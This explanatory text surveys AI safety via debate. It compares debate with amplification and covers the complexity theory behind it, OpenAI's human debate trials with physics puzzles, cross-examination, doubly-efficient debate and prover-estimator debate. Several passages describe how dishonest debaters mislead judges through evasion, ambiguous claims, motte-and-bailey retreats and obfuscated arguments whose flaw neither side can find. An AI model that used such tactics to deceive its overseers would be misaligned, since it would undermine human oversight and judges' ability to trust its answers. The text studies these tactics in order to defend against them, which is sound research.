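Amplification builds up the answer from every branch of the tree, while a debate follows the one branch that the debaters dispute. The two approaches match two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on games with polynomially many moves, and amplification matches the one based on recursion to polynomial depth. In theory, then, they should be able to handle the same problems.

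Amplification can use supervised learning, which gives the model a target answer at every step. Debate uses reinforcement learning and gives one verdict on the whole game, so a debater who loses after a hundred statements doesn't learn which one was the mistake. But amplification relies on a person, or a model trained to imitate one, to think of the right subquestions. In debate the opponent looks for them, which could be a big advantage when only one of thousands of possible subquestions would expose the error.

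To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, amplification would need something like a knockout tournament with ten rounds of comparisons, while a debate needs only two statements. If an amplified model miscounts the primes between 13 and 16, the mistake also carries into every larger count that includes that range, and no one is rewarded for finding it, as an opponent would be in a debate.

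Irving and colleagues proposed two hybrids of debate and amplification. Developers could start from amplification and train the model that asks the subquestions as an opponent, rewarding it for helping the judge catch inconsistent answers. This would add self-play to amplification and remove its dependence on human questions. Developers could also start from debate and train the debaters partly on statements written by people, so that they learn from examples as well as verdicts. Both hybrids would still need a judge who can recognise a correct final step.

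### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude more modestly that an AI system's limits could come from its own abilities and how well developers can train it, rather than from weak supervision.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the prime-counting game shows why they need it. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. According to Irving and colleagues, the time the best method takes to count primes roughly doubles with every two binary digits added to the upper limit of the range. Bob's task therefore soon becomes impossible as the range grows, even though the judge's work hardly increases.

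Halving also fails when the computation involves chance. Suppose Alice simulates a year of a company's sales, with some random variation each day. She can choose the variations so that every day looks normal but the year ends in a very improbable boom. Bob loses whichever day he challenges. Sometimes he can point to a suspicious total, such as daily variations that don't cancel out as they should, but Irving and colleagues doubt he always can. The theorem still holds if the question itself lists all the random numbers in advance, although they think real debaters could probably never learn to play that version. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to deal with both chance and the honest debater's impossible workload.

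The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that we can choose a judge who suits the problem. With human judges, we have to work with the judgment they have. Many people think that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. If the judge believes this, a debate about the number of primes up to 100 will favour the answer 26, when the correct answer is 25. Alice can safely count 91 as a prime, but if she honestly leaves it out, Bob can keep challenging the half of the range that contains 91 until the judge rules in his favour. Better debaters make this problem worse because they are better at finding the judge's mistakes.

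Finally, the theorem shows that a winning strategy exists but gives no way to find it. Go with a limit on the number of moves has a definite result under perfect play, yet nobody knows how to play perfectly on a full-sized board. Self-play has succeeded in such games, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why it should reliably reach perfect play. Even a small error rate can lose the debate. Suppose Alice's count contains exactly one false half at every stage, and Bob identifies it correctly 99 times out of 100. If he chooses wrongly once, he is attacking a true claim and can no longer win. Over a hundred challenges, he will expose her lie only about 37 per cent of the time.

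## How can a debater be held to one consistent story?

In the prime-counting game, Alice and Bob disagree about numbers but never about what a statement means. Debates in ordinary language are easier for a dishonest debater to exploit, as a team at OpenAI found when it ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes those trials and cross-examination, the rule the team devised in response.

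### The human trials

Contractors and the researchers themselves played the AI systems, debating physics questions they understood. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a worse answer and could mislead. The judge, who found the physics confusing, had to pick the right answer. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could get honest answers out of human experts, overseers would probably have the same trouble with AI systems that know more than any expert.

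The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. A question about slinkies worked badly because videos show what the spring does, but the team couldn't find a convincing explanation of why.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers read the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these workers with people who had seen no argument, or only one explanation that might be wrong. But the workers tended to rush, and even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers then dropped the comparisons and set a target for judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent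 of the time in at most ten minutes. Because failures were still easy to find, they tried new rules mostly among themselves, so their trials are better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

Many dishonest debaters avoided the question. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down so that each claim was true but together they pointed to the wrong answer.

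The team responded with a stricter format:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, with two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters in all.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, or to the way the parts fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections they have received.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
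5. The judge decides the whole debate on its last round, which should concern one very narrow claim.

To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. This format made objections harder to ignore, but it exposed another weakness, which is that a claim of a few dozen words can mean several things when separated from its context.

In another iceberg debate, a dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the air used to take up space below the waterline too, so the total displacement stays the same and the tub doesn't overflow. The dishonest debater can say they meant the ice alone if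 the honest debater disputes the increase, or the ice and air together if the honest debater disputes the overflow.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The honest debater can ask for a definition or explain the trick, but both use up the judge's attention, and the definition may be as vague as the original phrase. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is vague, because the 250-character limit will make the honest debater vague too.

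### Questioning a copy

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. In the rules that Barnes and colleagues proposed, it works as follows:

1. When Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Later, Bob picks the statement and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers, also in at most 200 characters, without having seen anything that happened after the statement.
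4. Bob may repeat this about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This costs an honest Alice little, since her copies will give the same answer each time.
5. Bob decides where to attack and quotes the answer as part of his argument.

The judge sees only what Bob quotes, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time.

In the team's example, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. As the dispute narrows, she claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She supports this by saying that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two between 5 and 10, which is true only if "between" includes 5.

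Without cross-examination, Alice can answer either of Bob's challenges by changing whether she meant to include 5. If Bob says "The only prime between 5 and 10 is 7", she answers "I was including 5." If he says "You've counted 5 twice", she answers "No, I was leaving it out, and three plus two makes five." The debate follows only one challenge, so the judge hears only one of these answers.

With cross-examination, Bob asks a saved copy of Alice what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols. The copy doesn't know which claim he will attack. It answers "Greater than 5 and at most 10." Bob then disputes the claim about two primes and quotes the answer, so Alice can't include 5 without contradicting herself in front of the judge. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have disputed her addition.

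The copy might also refuse to answer, or call the question badly framed. Bob can show the judge that response too, and the judge should then not let Alice base her argument on the disputed term. Barnes and colleagues admit that a debater might still get around the rule with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency. They found the rule promising in several practical examples, but they don't report accuracy figures with and without it.

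Since people can't be copied, the team came up with two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer may rewind the debate to the original statement and replay it from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could rewind forever. In the other, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has adjusted an answer, her teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question. Bob's teammate then guesses which answer came from Alice's teammate, and a correct guess wins the debate for Bob's side. The team had not tried this version when they published it. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so debaters who expect to lose have a reason to demand the test.

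### Further repairs

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the team kept changing the rules during 2020. Arguments about whether a claim was "true" could become arguments about the word itself, so the team asked judges which of two answers was better. They also let debaters argue about whether the answers given in a round supported the conclusion, which helps against claims that are true but misleading. Some dishonest debaters could keep returning to the same question and keep the debate from reaching a point the judge could understand, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

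Claims about probability needed different scoring. Suppose something has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 per cent. If the reward goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead proposed a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, each debater could lose the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The honest debater would then lose 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one 0.18.

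To be accepted, judges also had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Another person, who never saw the debate, decided what the original puzzle's wording meant.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ambiguity is an obstacle in the theory too. In the PSPACE argument, Alice writes down the state of a program at the midpoint of its run, and Bob challenges one half. This works only if the state is short enough for the judge to read. If the state is larger than the whole transcript, Alice can describe it only loosely. After a couple of rounds, huge numbers of states that fit her description may follow from the earlier state, and huge numbers may lead to the later one, while none does both. Bob then knows that Alice is wrong but can't tell which half to attack.

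With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, as she was at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state in the computation. This in effect commits her to the whole computation without her writing it down. Bob finds the faulty step and shows the judge the few bits around it. If Alice denies one of them, he asks copies about that bit until he gets an answer that contradicts her.

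This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long. In a larger version of the exam timetable example, there are still twenty slots but now 2¹⁰⁰ exams, and a short formula determines which pairs have a student in common. Nobody could write down the timetable, but a copy of Alice can name the slot of any one exam. If no valid timetable exists, any timetable Alice has in mind must put two clashing exams in the same slot. Bob names that pair, and the judge asks one copy of Alice about one exam and another copy about the other. Neither copy hears the other's question, so Alice can't adjust her timetable to the challenge.

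NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be much larger, though this is unproven. Cross-examination may let debate handle problems beyond NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 list that sorts debate and similar schemes by the problems they can handle, notes that its proofs give only lower bounds.

### What the copies must know and forget

The copies must not communicate or know anything about the later debate. Language models make this fairly easy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that one can query the same model with the later messages removed. They also use separate copies to produce random numbers that neither debater can rig.

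Bob also has to predict what Alice's copies will say, or he won't know where to attack. Barnes and colleagues assume that he can, because both debaters are copies of the same model and so "know everything the other knows". But two copies preparing opposite cases during a debate may work out different things, unless the developers let them share their internal calculations.

Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters because dishonest debaters in the same trials could build obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side could find.

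Training could also be unstable. A dishonest Alice needs to be unpredictable to Bob but consistent with her own copies, even though Bob is also a copy of her. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. A team with a fixed plan is easy to predict, and a team whose members choose at random will often choose different moves. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, in which case self-play has no stable pair of strategies to find.

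The researchers tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater proven to have lied once loses, and any point both debaters agree on counts as true. Honesty is then the best strategy if perfect honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But early in training both debaters may be somewhat dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

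### Writing everything out

Theory papers also use "cross-examination" for a procedure that needs no copies. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. As with saved copies, Alice commits to every detail before she knows what Bob will challenge. A written record can replace saved copies when the computation is short enough to write down.

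*Debate is efficient with your time* uses this procedure to work out how much a judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, under the best protocol, for the honest debater to always be able to win. The count includes bits from both the question and the debate. Debaters may write as much as they like.

Suppose a Boolean circuit can answer the question. This is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The judge then needs to read at most log(circuit size) + 3 bits, where size means the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, this makes 13 bits:

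1. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the number takes ten bits.
3. The judge reads those ten bits, then three more: the output of that gate and its two inputs. If an input comes straight from the question, the judge reads it there.

If every gate followed correctly from its inputs, the final output would be correct. So if the final output is wrong, at least one gate must be faulty, and Bob can point to it. If Alice instead reports every gate truthfully and the final output is 1, Bob points to the last gate, which refutes her claim.

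No protocol can do much better than the circuit method on questions where every bit of the input matters. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second can be in either of two places, depending on the first bit's value, and the third can be in any of four, depending on the first two. A judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^ℓ − 1 different places. To decide whether a million bits contain an even number of 1s, the judge must be able to reach all million, which takes at least 20 bits. The circuit method needs 23, if its gates can test whether two bits differ. Randomness reduces the minimum only slightly. A judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits for a question of n bits, or 17 in this case.

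The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. Here n is the length of the question, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n, so doubling the question's length raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the help of a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not on its content.

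One half of the proof starts with an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem, in which the judge runs a fast program on the whole transcript. Alice can also write out the steps of that program, and Bob can point to a faulty step, so the judge no longer has to run it. For the other half, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many positions in the transcript. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never look at, and a table of polynomial length, supplied as the hint, can tell the judge where to look next.

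Proving that any problem in P needs many more bits would be hard. If a problem needed log n + 6 bits, the upper bound would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is only about 5n gates, so proving that a problem needs log n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

A count of bits is a poor guide to how long a human judge would take. One bit might be the answer to whether a medical study has a serious flaw, which could take an expert a day to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions would change the total, and what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or don't know how the judge reaches a verdict. The judge in their model also knows exactly what each bit stands for. In the OpenAI trials, however, judges sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand the last claim,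 and the iceberg debate depended on the meaning of a single phrase.

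## Can the honest debater win without unlimited computation?

The 2018 theorem shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but that strategy may be impossible to carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest language model might have to search through every possible solution. If a solution consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. The theorem doesn't establish who wins when both sides have limited computing time.

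Doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, is a set of protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. For the questions these protocols cover, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie. The name comes from doubly-efficient interactive proofs, which complexity theorists developed for checking long calculations delegated to an untrusted computer.

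### What the definition requires

The definition describes a protocol by three quantities: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle that represents human judgment. Completeness requires that an honest Alice with a correct claim win with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that Alice win with probability at most s against an honest Bob if her claim is false. The value of c must be above one half and s below it. If the debate involves no chance, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise, developers can widen the gap between c and s by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

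A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater runs in time polynomial in the length of the question and the judge runs in time linear in the lengths of the question and a single oracle query. Ideally, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is.

For the debaters, the oracle represents their ability to predict what a person would say, which a language model learns from its training data and from earlier debates. They can lie about those predictions. For the judge, the oracle represents real people, so the number of queries the judge makes determines how much human input one training debate needs.

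Brown-Cohen and colleagues also keep Bob after training, whereas in the 2018 proposal the finished system could answer alone. When their finished system answers a user, the debate still runs, but without human judgments, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Finding one bad clause in a long contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use legal contracts as a motivating example, since a misplaced comma in one can cost millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses, and an expert would approve all but clause 700. Alice claims that every clause is sound.

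The debaters work from an agreed procedure. A reviewer reads the clauses in order and keeps a one-page note of the terms defined so far and whether any clause has failed. At each clause, the question is whether an expert would approve it, given the note.

1. Alice writes down the note as it should stand after clause 512. It records no failures, which is true.
2. Bob has run the same review, so he knows that the first half is fine, and he disputes the second half.
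3. Alice writes down the note after clause 768. It still records no failures, which is now false, so Bob disputes clauses 513 to 768.
4. They continue halving until, after ten notes, only clause 700 is left.
5. The judge checks that the notes are in the proper form and asks an expert about clause 700. The expert rejects it, and Bob wins.

A contract ten times as long would need about four more notes but still only one human judgment.

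In general, let T be the number of steps in the procedure and S the length of the note. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T. Alice needs to run the procedure only once. Bob may rerun the disputed stretch in every round, but each stretch is half as long as the last, so he runs about 2T steps in total. The log T factor covers keeping track of the current position. The judge reads about log T notes of length S, which takes O(S log T) time, and asks a constant number of human questions, O(1).

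This is the same halving as in the prime-counting game, and the paper describes it as a warm-up that closely follows classical results. The gain comes from restricting the questions to procedures a debater could actually run.

If the note is very long, the debaters can use the written form of cross-examination instead, so that the judge's time doesn't depend on S.

### When people disagree

Experts may disagree about a clause, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as random. Asking the oracle a question then means picking a person at random and recording their answer.

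Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the AI system a plan: find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment. For each such step, the protocol works as follows:

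1. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. For one study, she puts the probability of a clear flaw at 0.75.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the numbers are 0.62 and 0.51.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 1.13 becomes 0.13.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer to the step is yes. Since 0.13 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out.
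5. Bob may stop the debate here if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people that one question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides who wins.

The random numbers stop Alice from choosing a long run of lucky variations, as she did in the sales simulation. If one of the two numbers is truly random and independent of the other, the result in step 3 is random too, so neither debater can control it. Bob therefore disputes Alice's probabilities rather than the outcomes, since an honest debate can also have an unlikely outcome.

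Under this protocol, an honest Alice with a correct claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 40 per cent of the time against an honest Bob. The guarantee can't reach 100 per cent because the procedure is random. The theorem assumes only that the procedure gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time when everyone follows it.

### How far small errors can spread

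Nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice could exploit this by skewing every probability in her favour by too little for Bob to prove. Over thousands of steps, these small errors might change the conclusion.

To limit how much such errors affect the conclusion, the theorem also requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every oracle probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ.

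Suppose the procedure picks one member of a population at random and reports their answer to a yes-or-no question. If everyone's probability of saying yes rises by 0.1 percentage points, the probability that the procedure reports yes rises by the same amount, so K is 1. Now suppose the procedure reports whether the number of people who say yes, out of 1,000, is even or odd. If everyone is certain to say no, the count is zero, so the result is certain to be "even". If each person instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of saying yes, the result is "odd" about 43 per cent of the time, so K is at least 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it hardly makes sense to ask such a question when the individual answers are uncertain.

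That argument works less well for the paper's own contract example. Suppose a contract fails if an expert rejects any of its 1,024 clauses. If each clause's chance of rejection rises from zero to 0.1 per cent, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100 to 36 per cent. K is therefore at least 640, even though "Is every clause sound?" is a sensible question. Asking five people about each clause and taking the majority would reduce K to about 15, because a single stray vote could no longer fail the contract.

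K determines how expensive the protocol is. In the table, l is the length of one question to a person.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Whole procedure written out | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy judgment | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

For a procedure of T steps, K is at most a constant multiple of T. But because the number of judgments grows with K², the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. If T is a million, K has to be well below 1,000.

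### How large is the constant?

If K is 1, the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but the proof still uses about 19.9 million of them for one debate. It sets d = 150K and has the judge collect 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question.

The number is so large because the proof requires great precision. An honest Alice and the judge's poll must each be within 1/(8d), or 1/1,200, of the true probability. They can therefore differ by at most 1/600, which the judge uses as the threshold. Bob should object only if Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/300. Even if his estimate and the poll are each off by 1/1,200, Alice's figure will still differ from the poll by at least 1/600, and Bob will win. The poll therefore has to be precise enough to distinguish 75 per cent from about 75.2 per cent.

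The constants in the proof are large enough to make it work, but they aren't the smallest possible. Replacing 150 with 20 would reduce the poll to about 350,000 people. By the same algebra, an honest Alice would still win at least 59 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one at most 44 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the number of people by another factor of six. The proof also has to cover every procedure with a given K and the smallest lie that could matter. If Alice says 75 per cent and the truth is 30, a hundred people are enough to expose her. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of human judgments grows, since a plan with a million steps needs no more of them than one with a thousand, but it doesn't give the number needed for an experiment.

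The honest debater also has a large workload. In the proof, a debater estimates each probability by simulating many human answers. With K = 1 and 1,000 steps, this takes about 50 million simulated answers per step, or 50 billion in total. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would avoid most of this work.

The project also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. In the forum thread *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the Lean proof covers the correctness of the noisy protocol. It counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory use. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues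 advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. The Lean proof gives us good reason to believe the theorem, but a computer can't check whether people and language models behave as the theorem assumes.

### When the model proposes the solution

So far, someone else has supplied the plan, and Alice only has to carry it out. But in practice, the researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave the method to the AI system.

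Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case by letting Alice begin with a witness, a proposed solution that others can check, like the finished exam timetable in the earlier NP example. Here, the witness is a plan for the caffeine review together with a step-by-step argument that the plan is sound. The debate then follows a fixed procedure of checking each step of the argument and then carrying out the plan. Bob can object to a bad reason for choosing the plan as well as to a mistake in carrying it out. The judge's workload has the same form as before, except that T now includes the time needed to check Alice's argument.

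The authors consider such tasks arguably the most important for safety, because an AI system that proposes a plan has to show that the plan will have the desired outcome. But the limit on the honest debater's computing time applies only once she has the witness, and finding one may take far longer. Bob can still beat Alice if she proposes a bad plan, but the protocol doesn't ensure that she will find a good plan when one exists, and she loses if she can't.

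### Checking without an opponent

The single-system methods described earlier also keep human effort low. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε human judgments, where ε is the share of wrong answers the result can tolerate. This bound holds only against a cheating system with limited computing time. Their protocols for cheaters with unlimited time need more judgments when later questions depend on earlier answers. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) develops methods of this kind for computations that are still running, with certificates that the system updates as it goes.

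Doubly-efficient debate withstands a cheater with unlimited time, and its halving protocol works even when a single wrong answer would reverse the result, but it needs an honest opponent. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* They suggest that the person or laboratory answering the oracle's questions could instead attach a cryptographic signature to each answer, so that the AI system couldn't invent any. This makes checking fast without an opponent or a robust computation. However, the experts would have to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, including all 1,024 about the contract, whereas a debater can predict most of the answers and leave only the disputed one to a person.

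### The argument has to be checkable in full

The most serious limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that its theorems cover only computations that Alice can write down as a polynomial-length transcript, which a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Debate reduces the number of steps that anyone actually checks, but a person must still be able to judge each one.

This requirement suits the contract and the caffeine review, where the work divides into clauses and studies, but not the weather forecaster in Irving's earlier example, who relies only on a feeling. A neural network may similarly reach a correct answer through a calculation that is short enough to run but has no steps a person could assess. In that case, the honest debater has no steps to write down, even if she is right.

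The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. The guarantees cover only who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

Dropping the requirement for a full transcript would bring back the earlier problem. In the 2018 game, debaters can argue about computations far too long for anyone to write out, but a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that the honest one would need exponential time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a model between these two could let the honest debater win efficiently without requiring an argument that a person could check in full.

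## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the debaters can again break large claims into smaller ones as they go. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true instead of finding the flaw.

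### Arguments with a hidden flaw

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know that one exists. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Bob knows she is wrong because he runs the Miller-Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. One of these ten subclaims must be false, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Bob can't identify the false one without making progress on factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. RSA encryption relies on such factoring being infeasible.

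In the 2018 game, Bob would have to guess which of the ten subclaims is false, with a one in ten chance of being right. Alice would then split the interval in that subclaim into ten more. If x has 2,048 binary digits, it takes about 308 rounds to get down to a single number, and Bob must guess right every time.

Barnes and Christiano use a number of this size as their example, but they don't think it would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They worry more about the physics puzzles in their trials, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had studied. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that an honest debater might also make. The subclaim should be probably true if the debater's answer is right and have about an even chance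 of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion.

An honest argument can look much like one with a flaw that neither debater can find. When Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, each had about thirty claims before they had expanded half of it, and the judge often needed to be 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says it has a mistake somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks is correct.

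*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the problem with a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are.

### A round of the debate

Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The system draws a random yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then works as follows:

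1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the current claim into subclaims. Everyone has agreed in advance how the subclaims decide the claim, for example that all of them, or most of them, must be true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system draws an answer for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and combines them, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
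5. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by a weight for the round. If she said "too high", she receives the estimate minus the result, with the same weight. If she said "about right", she receives nothing.
6. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

On average, step 5 rewards Alice for any gap between Bob's earlier estimate and what his new estimates imply, but only if she predicts the direction of the gap. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw. The weights grow each round, so this final comparison counts most.

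If the last claim concerns part of a proof, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies that part, as in cross-examination.

### The ten intervals again

Bob has run the primality test, so he gives Alice's claim that x is prime a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each subclaim, "no factor here", has a probability of 90 per cent. His estimates are consistent because a single false subclaim makes the main claim false. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten were true would have been 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and Alice could have collected a reward for the mismatch with his estimate of 0 for the main claim.

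Alice must now choose an interval and a direction. Suppose she chooses the fourth interval, says that 90 per cent is too low, and the judge can check the answer. Nine times out of ten, there is no factor and she gains 0.1; otherwise, there is one and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and saying "too high" does no better. To gain on average, she would have to know something about where the factor is. Bob can do the same calculations as Alice, so he would then know it too and change his probabilities.

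If the debate continues, Alice splits the fourth interval into ten, and Bob gives each new piece a 1 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice still can't tell where he is wrong. She also gets no reward from the draw at the start, because Bob's probability of 0 never produces "prime". If she had answered "composite", she would have received that reward every time. Alice therefore does slightly better by being honest than by lying, even though Bob never finds the factor.

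### Provability

For honesty to pay, the honest argument has to meet two conditions: provability and stability.

Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies that Alice could use, such as all language models of a certain size. An argument is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 gives the correct answer to the main question, to every subclaim and to every claim that reaches the judge. This means Alice has to know the answers to the smaller questions she raises, which is not the case for the ten intervals.

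In the comments on the forum post, Irving explained that without this condition, Alice could translate any problem into polynomials, as in Shamir's method. This would always produce plenty of apparently independent evidence, but the debaters might be unable to evaluate it.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have the same abilities. Irving told a commenter that the protocol fails if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Developers would have to use the same or similar models for both roles and perhaps let Bob read Alice's thoughts. Irving expects that a much stronger Alice would find arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

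### Stability

Stability measures how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Let zᵢ be the correct answer to subclaim i (1 for true, 0 for false) and pᵢ the probability that Bob gives it. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every error size ε:

if |pᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε for every subclaim, then P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρε.

A low ρ means the argument is robust. Similarly, scientists who combine many studies check whether leaving out any one of them changes the overall result.

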